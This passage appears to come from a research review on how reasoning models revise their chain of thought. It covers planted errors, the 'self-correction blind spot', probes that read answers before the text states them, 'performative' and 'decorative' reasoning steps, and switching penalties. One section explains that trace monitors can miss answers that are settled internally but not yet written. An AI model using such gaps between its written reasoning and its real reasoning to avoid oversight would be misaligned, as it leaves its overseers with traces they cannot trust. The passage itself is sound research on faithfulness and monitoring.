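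### Unfamiliar text

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested more directly whether it matters who wrote the text around an error. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the model that had started the solution finished it. In a second condition, all seven continued from altered openings written by another model.

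On GSM8K, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 95.2% of problems without interference, 66.4% after an error in its own opening, and 24.0% after an error in the other model's opening. Silver and colleagues observed that whether QwQ started checking its work depended on the style of the opening. DeepSeek-R1 was much less sensitive. It solved 96.4% without interference, and 89.3% and 87.0% in the same two error conditions.

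This result complicates the worry that planted errors are too easy to catch because they look foreign to the model. QwQ-32B-Preview found it harder to recover from errors in text it hadn't written, much as paraphrasing made recovery harder for the models in the previous experiment. A model that scores low on such a test may still be able to catch the same error in its own writing, because the foreign text may have suppressed its usual checking.

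Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B solved a little over 40% of problems after an error was introduced into their own openings, while the three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters solved only 9 to 12%. Some errors were easy to correct from the question alone. In one problem, the altered text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and Llama pointed out that the problem specified 1.2. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they introduced may have been easier to correct than natural ones.

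### The same error in a user's message

A model may be able to correct an error but fail to do so in its own writing. To separate these possibilities, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The difference in accuracy gives what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

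Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that accuracy was about two thirds lower when the error was in the model's own reply. This figure compares overall accuracies, so it isn't an exact count of missed errors. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This table gives the models' average accuracy on the three sets of problems.

| Problems and errors | Error in model's reply | Same, with "Wait" added | Error in user's message |
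|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with wrong answers | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School word problems with planted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. But part of the blind spot may come from training, which teaches chat models to stop after an answer. In Tsui's simplest example, the reply to "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" already contains "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn. Adding "Wait" makes it unnatural to stop there, so the model has to consider the answer again.

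Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they did better with errors in their own replies than with errors in the user's message. Qwen3-32B allows a direct comparison because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. With errors in its own reply, its average accuracy was 4.5% with thinking off, 79.3% with thinking off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with thinking on. One exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 46.2% on the trivial questions when the error was in its own reply, compared with 90.6% when it was in the user's message.

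Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In several common fine-tuning sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no correction markers, while two large sets of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 markers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On the school word problems, its accuracy when its own reply contained errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, so the result fits the view that models learn to revise from training data.

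Tsui also found a direction in the models' activations that distinguishes a user's error from the model's own. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the user-error side raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while steering in a random direction had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way.

The results were very different for natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that three small chat models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Some of these problems were probably too hard for the models, but after Tsui removed the olympiad-level problems from one test set, the models still corrected only about 10 to 13% of the errors on it. So the models' failure to correct most natural errors wasn't mainly due to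 the errors appearing in their own replies.

### Noticing and repairing

A model that fails to correct a natural error may not have noticed it, or may have noticed but been unable to fix it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in four instruction-tuned models without reasoning training: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

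Each model attempted each of a set of school and competition mathematics problems eight times. After every step, it had to state its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. For each model, Theron kept the problems it solved in 15 to 85% of its attempts, so that it should have been able to repair its errors. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each failed attempt, and its answer matched a manual check exactly on 28 of 30 traces.

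The models showed almost no sign of noticing errors. At the first wrong step, their confidence that the solution was on track still averaged 95.1 to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated valid steps from invalid ones little better than chance. The models may have had some internal sign of trouble that their stated confidence didn't reflect, since a model can easily fall into repeating "95%" after every step.

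To test whether models would correct an error, Theron cut off the solutions just after the first wrong step and replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10%. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own confidence and added "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", where k was the number of the wrong step. Theron also changed the stated confidence after correct steps. The table shows how often each model then reached the right answer.

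| Model | Wrong step, 95% confidence | Wrong step, 10% confidence | Wrong step, error pointed out | Correct step, 95% confidence | Correct step, 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

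Low stated confidence increased correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points. Theron concludes that self-correction is limited by noticing errors, not by repairing them. The results support the claim about noticing more strongly than the claim about repair, because the models were weak at both. Even when the prompt pointed out the wrong step, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time on problems it could sometimes solve.

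Doubt also reduced accuracy when it followed correct steps. When Llama was told to re-examine its work whenever its confidence was low, an unjustifiably low confidence value of 10% reduced its accuracy by 22.8 points compared with a value of 95%. Raising doubt therefore helps only if a large enough share of it follows real errors. Theron calculated that, without the extra instruction, the break-even share was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama and 67% for Mistral. In the trained OLMo-3, about 24% of uses of "wait" would follow an error if one step in ten were wrong. If doubt were equally indiscriminate in these four models, each would lose more right answers than it gained. Reasoning models seem to avoid most of this harm because their checks rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one.

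### Errors designed to mislead

Recovery also depends on how persuasive the error is. In tests by Li and Goyal (2025), a short distracting or corrupted passage made strong mathematics models fail on questions they had previously answered correctly (cited in Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*). The models often followed the passage instead of questioning it, and larger models could be affected more.

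Li and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to resist corrupted passages in their reasoning. Each model played two roles. In one, it rewrote about a tenth of a correct trace to make the solution fail, and earned a reward if it did. In the other, it continued from the corrupted trace and earned a reward for reaching the right answer. As the model became harder to fool, it also had to write better corruptions.

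At first, the models almost never recovered from corrupted passages, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reward. To solve this, the researchers showed the model the original and corrupted passages side by side, had it write a repair, and then trained it to produce that repair from the corrupted version alone. The trained models recovered more often, and many also became more accurate on ordinary problems. The models needed this training, which suggests that rewarding final answers doesn't reliably teach a model to treat its own trace as possibly wrong.

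This seems to conflict with the near-perfect recovery that von Recum and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that one wrong sentence from a model asked to make a mistake is easier to reject than a longer passage from a model trained to cause failure.

### Why natural revision so rarely corrects an answer

Larger reasoning models recover from most ordinary planted errors, yet in most models that Kang and colleagues studied, fewer than 2% of the reflections they counted turned a wrong answer into a right one. Both can be true, partly because most steps are correct, so a model can respond to most of its errors and still make mostly unnecessary checks. If one step in fifty is wrong, for example, the trained OLMo-3 would write "wait" after about 74% of errors, but only about 6% of its uses of "wait" would follow an error.

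Kang and colleagues also started counting only at the first candidate answer, so they would have missed cases where the model quickly corrected an intermediate step, and most planted errors are in intermediate steps. An error that leads to a wrong candidate answer has already got past any checks the model made along the way, so it is likely to be unusually hard for that model to detect.

Natural errors are probably also harder to catch in the first place. In the experiments by Tsui and Theron, models that could correct many planted errors, or sometimes solve the whole problem, missed most of their own mistakes. Those were small chat models, and reasoning models may do better. Applying Theron's method to a reasoning model could settle this. Researchers would locate the first natural error in each trace, then measure how often the model questions that step and how often it repairs it.

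## Does a written change of mind match a change inside the model?

When a model writes "Wait, that's wrong", the answer it is heading for may have changed or stayed the same. The way larger models recover from planted errors is consistent with a change. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to estimate what the model would answer at each point in a trace without relying on its wording.

### Reading an answer before the model gives it

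The simpler method is to force an early answer. Researchers cut the trace off, add text that ends the reasoning and opens the answer, and record the probability of each option. This uses the model's own computation and needs no training. But the sudden ending is unlike the model's normal text, so the forced answer may not be the one it was going to give. The model also does some new computation as it answers, so it may not have settled on that answer before the cut.

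The alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, from the first part of its trace. A linear probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice among four options only 31.9% of the time. An attention probe, which combines activations across tokens and learns which tokens to weight most, reached 88.0%, averaged over all positions in the trace.

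Probes can also mislead, because a successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) draws this distinction. The attention probe learned to predict the final answer, so its early output is a forecast, which on an easy question could be right before the model has settled on an answer.

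### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared both methods with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read only the text. They gave it the same partial traces and asked which answer the reasoning model seemed likely to give, with "N/A" as an option. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. Both models answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

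On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could find a commitment to an answer in the text. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe assigned one option more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and that confidence did not change. On GPQA, the accuracy of all three methods started much lower and improved gradually.

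To measure the difference, the researchers compared how quickly the methods' accuracy rose over the course of a trace:

gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|.

They calculated the same gap for forced answers.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
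| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means that the answer became clear from the text about as fast as the probe's accuracy improved. This describes R1 on GPQA well, but GPT-OSS much less well. The measure leaves out any constant lead, so the gap would be zero even if the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor. The monitor's prompt also favored "N/A" over an early guess, which probably delayed its predictions on every question.

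Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. They suggest this happens because training rewards right answers and gives the model little reason to be brief or to reveal its answer early. The extra text often made little difference to the result. When they stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, which is harder, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens.

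How hard a question is depends on the model. At the start of MMLU traces, the probes were less accurate for distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters than for the full model, and they were near chance for the smallest version. Smaller models may have to work out answers that R1 can recall from memory.

### Revision in confident traces

If revision were only a habit of style, it should be about as common when the model's answer is settled as when it isn't. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of "inflection point": backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They counted a trace as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU, 215 of 522 traces from R1 and 124 of 514 from GPT-OSS met this standard. The table shows inflection points per 1,000 steps, where a step is a paragraph of the trace.

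| Inflection point | R1, highly confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, highly confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realisation | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtrack | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

Both models revised about twice as often per step when the probe was less confident. This is good evidence that revision isn't purely decorative, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The overall rates (38 per 1,000 steps for R1 and 89 for GPT-OSS) imply that about 85% of R1's inflection points and 90% of GPT-OSS's were in traces where the probe was less confident, but those traces also contained about 72% and 84% of the steps. They didn't all contain large shifts either, since a trace where the probe's confidence stayed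 at 80% throughout would be in the same group.

The comparison is also between different questions, so harder questions could cause both the lower confidence and the extra revision, even if no individual "wait" marked a change in the answer the model was going to give.

### Do the two changes happen together?

Boppana and colleagues looked for a closer link in time. They defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the probe's leading answer from one step to the next, and checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. They also checked whether shifts followed inflection points.

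For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. This would fit the model changing course internally before writing about it. But the pattern did not hold on GPQA, and shifts were hardly more common after inflection points on either benchmark.

The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. According to the main text, its inflection points tended to come before shifts, which would suggest that writing the doubt helped to change the answer. According to the appendix, reconsiderations on MMLU also tended to come after shifts, appearing in 59% of stretches after a shift and 35% of stretches without one. But on GPQA, inflection points were less common after shifts. Changing the size of shift or the length of the stretch altered the results substantially, and the researchers concluded that there was no consistent pattern. Their evidence therefore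 links revision to uncertainty about a question as a whole, but not reliably to a change at the moment of revision.

Individual traces can still show a close match. On a question about Python 3, R1 first applied Python 2 syntax, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 corrected itself to account for the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction switched to the new answer at about the same time.

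A revision can reflect a real change inside the model even if its timing doesn't match a change in the probe's output. The probe tracks only the final choice among four options, and many revisions concern something smaller. A model that corrects an arithmetic slip may have favored the same option before and after the correction, in which case the probe would show no change.

### Internal signs of a wrong answer

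A model might instead revise because its activations encode that its current answer is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations contain this information in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They used QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" opened a new line of reasoning, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe then used the model's activations at the end of each part to estimate whether that part's answer was right.

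The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on competition problems from MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH worked just as well on school word problems, but one trained on the school problems scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. The probes may therefore have learned signs of a right answer that are specific to mathematics. A weaker signal was present before the model had finished writing the answer.

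The models made poor use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH barely changed (88.2%, against 88.6% without early stopping). Without early stopping, it often kept checking answers that its activations already indicated were probably right. A "wait" at such a point is unlikely to be a response to an internal sign of error, although the check may still be worthwhile in case the answer is wrong.

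Later work found that these probes reveal less than their scores suggest, because most of what they predict can also be predicted from the text of the trace. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. The probe predicted whether a trace would end in the right answer with an AUC of 0.81. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked and backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

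Subhnil and colleagues also looked for the step after which a failing trace almost never reached the right answer, by restarting each trace from many points and letting the model finish it several times. At the end of these unrecoverable traces, the probe for the larger model still rated 81% of them more likely right than wrong. It made the same mistake on 47% of the failing traces from which the model could still have recovered. But a probe with a different training design, using the same activations, showed the opposite pattern.

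None of the individual probes the researchers tested located the fatal step better than a simple rule based on the length of the trace. They had estimated that step from only 4 to 16 attempts per point, so errors in their labels may have hidden a real signal. For now, probes are better at detecting that an answer may be wrong than at finding where the model should have backtracked.

### What comes before "wait"

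Activations also contain information about whether the model is about to backtrack. In *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a classifier based on the text reached an AUC of up to 0.80. Probes trained on activations did better. The best one caught 47% of backtracks, with false alarms on 5% of other chunks. Since only 3 to 10% of chunks contained a backtrack, only about a fifth to a half of its alarms would be correct. A signal that precedes backtracking also doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

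Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, tried to identify what comes before the word. They studied R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, the same pair in which Ward and colleagues had found a backtracking direction. They trained a crosscoder, which breaks the activations of both models into a common set of features, and estimated how each of its 32,768 features affected the next word. The score for feature j is

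mⱼ = P("wait") − P("wait" with feature j set to zero),

so a positive score means that the feature makes "wait" more likely. They examined the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

The researchers steered all 100 features on one problem, which asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Some suppressing features made the model return to its starting point, express uncertainty or wrap up, while many of the promoting features just made it repeat "wait". The researchers then tested four of the features on 100 problems from MATH-500. All four made the traces 21 to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed within three points of its original 81% for the three suppressing features and fell to 61% for the promoting one.

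These features clearly influence what the model writes next. But a feature that detects errors should raise accuracy when it triggers useful checks, and none of the four raised it by more than chance could explain.

The same word can also play different roles within a trace. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, cut traces at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each one. The probability often jumped. They labelled each "wait" before the largest jump "rethink" and each one after it "recall". Before the jump, the model often tried an alternative, as in "Wait, but in this case". Afterwards, it usually checked or repeated a result it already had.

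The s1.1-32B model, which its developers fine-tuned on only about 1,000 traces, used "rethink" about 1.5 times as often as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But when the R1 model used the word, the probability of the right answer was about four times as likely to rise afterward by more than 80 percentage points. A model can apparently pick up the word from a small set of examples without learning to use it as effectively.

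The labels depend only on position, and the researchers could identify the jump only by looking back over the whole trace. Many other words also come shortly before the jump. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, so it doesn't show that any "wait" caused a jump.

### Can writing the doubt change the answer?

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that written doubt both reports an internal state and can affect the reasoning that follows, because later tokens can depend on a sentence saying that a step may be wrong. On this account, "aha" moments help because they turn hidden uncertainty into text the model can use.

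The researchers distinguish reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or a failed check, from proactive correction, in which the model questions a step with no obvious problem. They had GPT-5 label corrections that led to a right answer. In two Qwen3 reasoning models and two models distilled from R1, 22 to 35% of these corrections were proactive. Six base and ordinary Qwen models rarely corrected themselves, and when they did, it was almost always in response to visible errors.

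On average, only 24.4% of proactive doubt occurred when the reasoning had gone wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. We can't tell whether this is better than chance without knowing how often the reasoning was wrong at points where the model expressed no doubt. Kim and colleagues argue that imprecise doubt is still useful because some errors never produce a contradiction and would otherwise go unnoticed.

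They also offer a mathematical argument. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. Suppose that, while H is above some level η, the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ at each step, and that each expression lowers H by at least δ. The expected number of steps before H falls to η is then at most

(H₀ − η) / (ρδ),

where H₀ is the uncertainty at the start. With four equally likely options, H₀ is 2 bits. If η is 0.5 bits, and the model expresses doubt on 5% of steps and gains 0.5 bits each time, the limit is 60 steps.

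The result follows almost directly from the assumption that doubt always lowers uncertainty, so the proof adds little evidence that it does. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer, which lowers its uncertainty (H) without making it more accurate. The account also overstates the need to write uncertainty down. A language model can use its activations from earlier tokens when it computes a new one, so doubt it never writes can still affect what it writes next.

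An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives the account better support. They took failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut them at several points and let the models continue, with or without a short expression of doubt. Phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" led to the right answer in around 15% of cases, even though they didn't identify the error. Near the end of a trace, the models almost never recovered without such a phrase. The test used only failed attempts, so it couldn't measure how many right answers the same phrase would have spoiled. But it shows that written doubt can change the outcome even when it comes from the experimenters and so reflects nothing inside the model.

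### The True-Thinking Score

A model may also write a check and then ignore it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, proposed a True-Thinking Score to measure how much each step affects the answer. They slightly change the numbers in a step, force an early answer straight after it, and see how far the probability of the model's original final answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

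TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| ),

where y* is the final answer, C is the earlier text, s is the step, and C′ and s′ are the altered versions. The first difference measures whether the answer needs the step when everything else is in place. The second measures whether the step can support the answer when the earlier text is unreliable.

Suppose a model reaches the answer 600 and then checks it by another method. These invented figures give the probability of 600 in each condition.

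| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The differences are 0.02 and 0.30, so the score is 0.16. The check makes little difference when the earlier work is sound but helps considerably when it isn't. If the check had no effect, the two figures in each row would be the same and the score would be zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They call steps with almost no effect on the answer "decorative". On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Corrupting the check changed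 the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

The researchers then tried to make models use steps that they had ignored. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring steps. They applied it to cases where the model had written a correct check but followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer. At the most effective layer, steering corrected about 51% of these answers, which indicates that the checks contained usable information that the model had failed to use.

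Some of that recovery may have come simply from disturbing the model. In a related test on MATH, steering R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to ignore a corrupted step corrected 69.2% of its wrong answers, but random vectors of the same size also corrected 30.2%. When researchers instead tried to steer the model to follow a corrupted step, the steering direction changed 49.8% of answers, while random vectors changed only 2.0%. The second comparison is better evidence that the direction affects whether the model uses a step.

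### Pretence or redundancy?

A low score doesn't show that the model is pretending to think. If a trace reaches the same answer in two independent ways, corrupting one leaves the other intact. On an easy problem, the model may answer from the question alone, which would explain why the trigonometric check had so little effect. A model may also recognise a changed number as an error and ignore it, which is a sign of robustness.

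Another of Zhao and colleagues' results is consistent with redundancy. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps on MATH, the model kept most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Much of the text was unnecessary for the answers, but that doesn't make it deceptive.

The score also misses delayed effects, because it is measured by forcing an answer immediately after each step. A sentence that sets up a calculation may not affect that answer, even if later working depends on it. This may be one reason later steps tended to score higher.

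In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a method that can detect such effects. They compared traces that kept a given sentence with traces in which the model wrote something different in its place, letting the model continue each trace to a final answer. The most influential sentences were typically ones that made a plan or backtracked.

This is compatible with the many low scores that Zhao and colleagues found. A sentence such as "Wait, try another method" contains no result, so it may hardly change the answer the model would give immediately, but it can determine what the model writes next. A trace can contain a few backtracks that change a great deal among many checks that change nothing. To show pretence, researchers would need evidence that the model wrote the doubt to create a false impression, and none of these experiments tested for that.

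### Reading "wait" as a sign of doubt

The word "wait" in a trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model has found a mistake or lost confidence in its answer. Repeated revision is better evidence that the model finds the question hard, but the twofold difference that Boppana and colleagues measured is too small to show whether this is true of any one response. The text after "wait" is more informative. If the candidate answer changes, the reader can see that the trace has revised it. If the answer stays the same, the reader can't tell whether the model used the check or ignored it. Confident prose is no more reliable as a guide, because a wrong step can lead to fluent reasoning with no visible contradiction.

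The same problem affects automated monitors that read traces for signs of bad reasoning or harmful intentions. On easy questions, a model may be heading for an answer long before its text shows it, so a monitor that waits for an explicit conclusion may act too late. A sentence in the trace may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Probes can give earlier warning, but developers need to test them on the kind of task they will be used to monitor. Zhang and colleagues' probes for mathematics worked poorly on logic puzzles. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved Subhnil and colleagues' predictions of which traces would fail, so it is sensible to use probes and text together.

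Users of closed models can't run probes, but they can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Disagreement between the answers is a more direct sign of uncertainty than the word "wait", although a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

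## Do models settle too early or switch too often?

A model that can revise its reasoning may still do so at the wrong time. Some researchers find that reasoning models abandon good approaches before working them through, which they call underthinking. Others find premature commitment, in which a model sticks with a wrong answer or a bad first move. The two problems seem to need opposite remedies, since training a model to persist could reduce underthinking but make premature commitment worse.

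### Approaches dropped too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied underthinking in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview. To divide each trace into approaches, or "thoughts", they collected phrases, such as "alternatively", that QwQ used when it changed direction. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these phrases in the traces and judge which ones marked a real change of approach.

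On AIME 2024, wrong responses contained about five times as many switches as right ones (418% more) and were a little over three times as long (225% more tokens). Much of the difference in the number of switches therefore comes from length, though the models also switched roughly 1.6 times as often per token in wrong responses.

A model that switches approaches and still fails may have dropped a good one or never found one. To tell these cases apart, the researchers asked two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 whether each thought could lead to the right answer. They counted a thought as correct if either model was fully confident that it could. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

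The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a test on 90 thoughts, the judges wrongly accepted about 18% of the incorrect ones. If those mistakes were independent, a trace with seven incorrect thoughts would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.818⁷) of containing at least one that the judges accepted. Mistakes within a trace are probably related, which would lower that chance, but they could still explain much of the 70%. The judges also saw the correct answer, which may have made vague beginnings look more promising.

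Wang and colleagues measure underthinking with the score

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ),

where N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores zero. In one QwQ trace with 25 thoughts, the first correct thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, which gives 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. The model went on to guess the answer.

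DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 on the hardest MATH-500 problems, 0.59 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.37 on AIME 2024. QwQ scored 0.58, 0.48 and 0.65 on the same sets. Higher scores are worse, so DeepSeek-R1 did worse on two of the three sets despite being the more accurate model. The score doesn't distinguish a model that never returns to a good idea from one that returns to it and makes a mistake. Every false positive from the judges also raises the score.

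### Making models persist

If models switch too often, making them switch less should raise their accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this by subtracting 3 from the model's raw score for words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of writing such a word by e³, or about 20, so a 50% chance of writing it next falls to about 5%.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per trace | Switching words with penalty |
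|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, so some of the switching was probably harmful. But the gains were not proportional to the reduction in switching. DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than half as many switching words and gained one point, while QwQ gained almost six points on AIME 2024 although its switching changed only slightly. Telling DeepSeek-R1 in the prompt to complete every idea lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points.

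The penalty discourages good switches as well as bad ones. In *SmartSwitch*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to be more selective by using a process reward model, which scores the quality of reasoning steps. When a reasoning model switches, the reward model scores the approach it has just left. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch and adds a sentence prompting the reasoning model to explore that approach further. It does this at most three times per problem.

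With a threshold of 0.70, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 79.5% to 86.7%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. But at either 0.69 or 0.71, QwQ-32B scored 73.3%, worse than with no intervention, and the smaller model scored 30.0%. It is hard to see why the method would work at 0.70 but not at 0.69 or 0.71.

Chance is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as averages over 32 attempts, but all ten of their main SmartSwitch scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, as they would if the model had attempted each problem once. If the scores do come from single attempts, each extra problem solved adds 3.3 points, and picking the best threshold could account for much of the gain. The test of intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, is more informative. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 18.9%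 on AIME 2025 with these interventions and 20.0% without any, so indiscriminate persistence didn't help.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to persist selectively. At each switch, they had the model continue the approach it was leaving, and made it almost impossible for the model to write words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the continuation reached the right answer, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to the text it had originally written after the switch.

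They applied this to four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across three sets of mathematics problems and one of coding problems, the models used 19 to 35% fewer tokens on average and became 1.9 to 4.0 points more accurate. In the same tests, the penalty on words that signal a switch raised average accuracy by less than two points but lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 62.1% to 58.3%.

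The savings in tokens are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's improvement on AIME 2024, from 62.1% to 64.6%, amounts to six more correct answers in 240 attempts. The preferred continuations lacked "wait" and "but", so the training discouraged checking as well as switching. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from staying with good approaches.

### Bursts of backtracking

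*The Shape of Overthinking* links wrong answers to serious backtracks late in a trace, based on 100 Qwen3-8B traces for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking turned off, scored how seriously each line of a trace reversed earlier work. Backtracks counted as part of the same burst if each began within 500 words of the one before.

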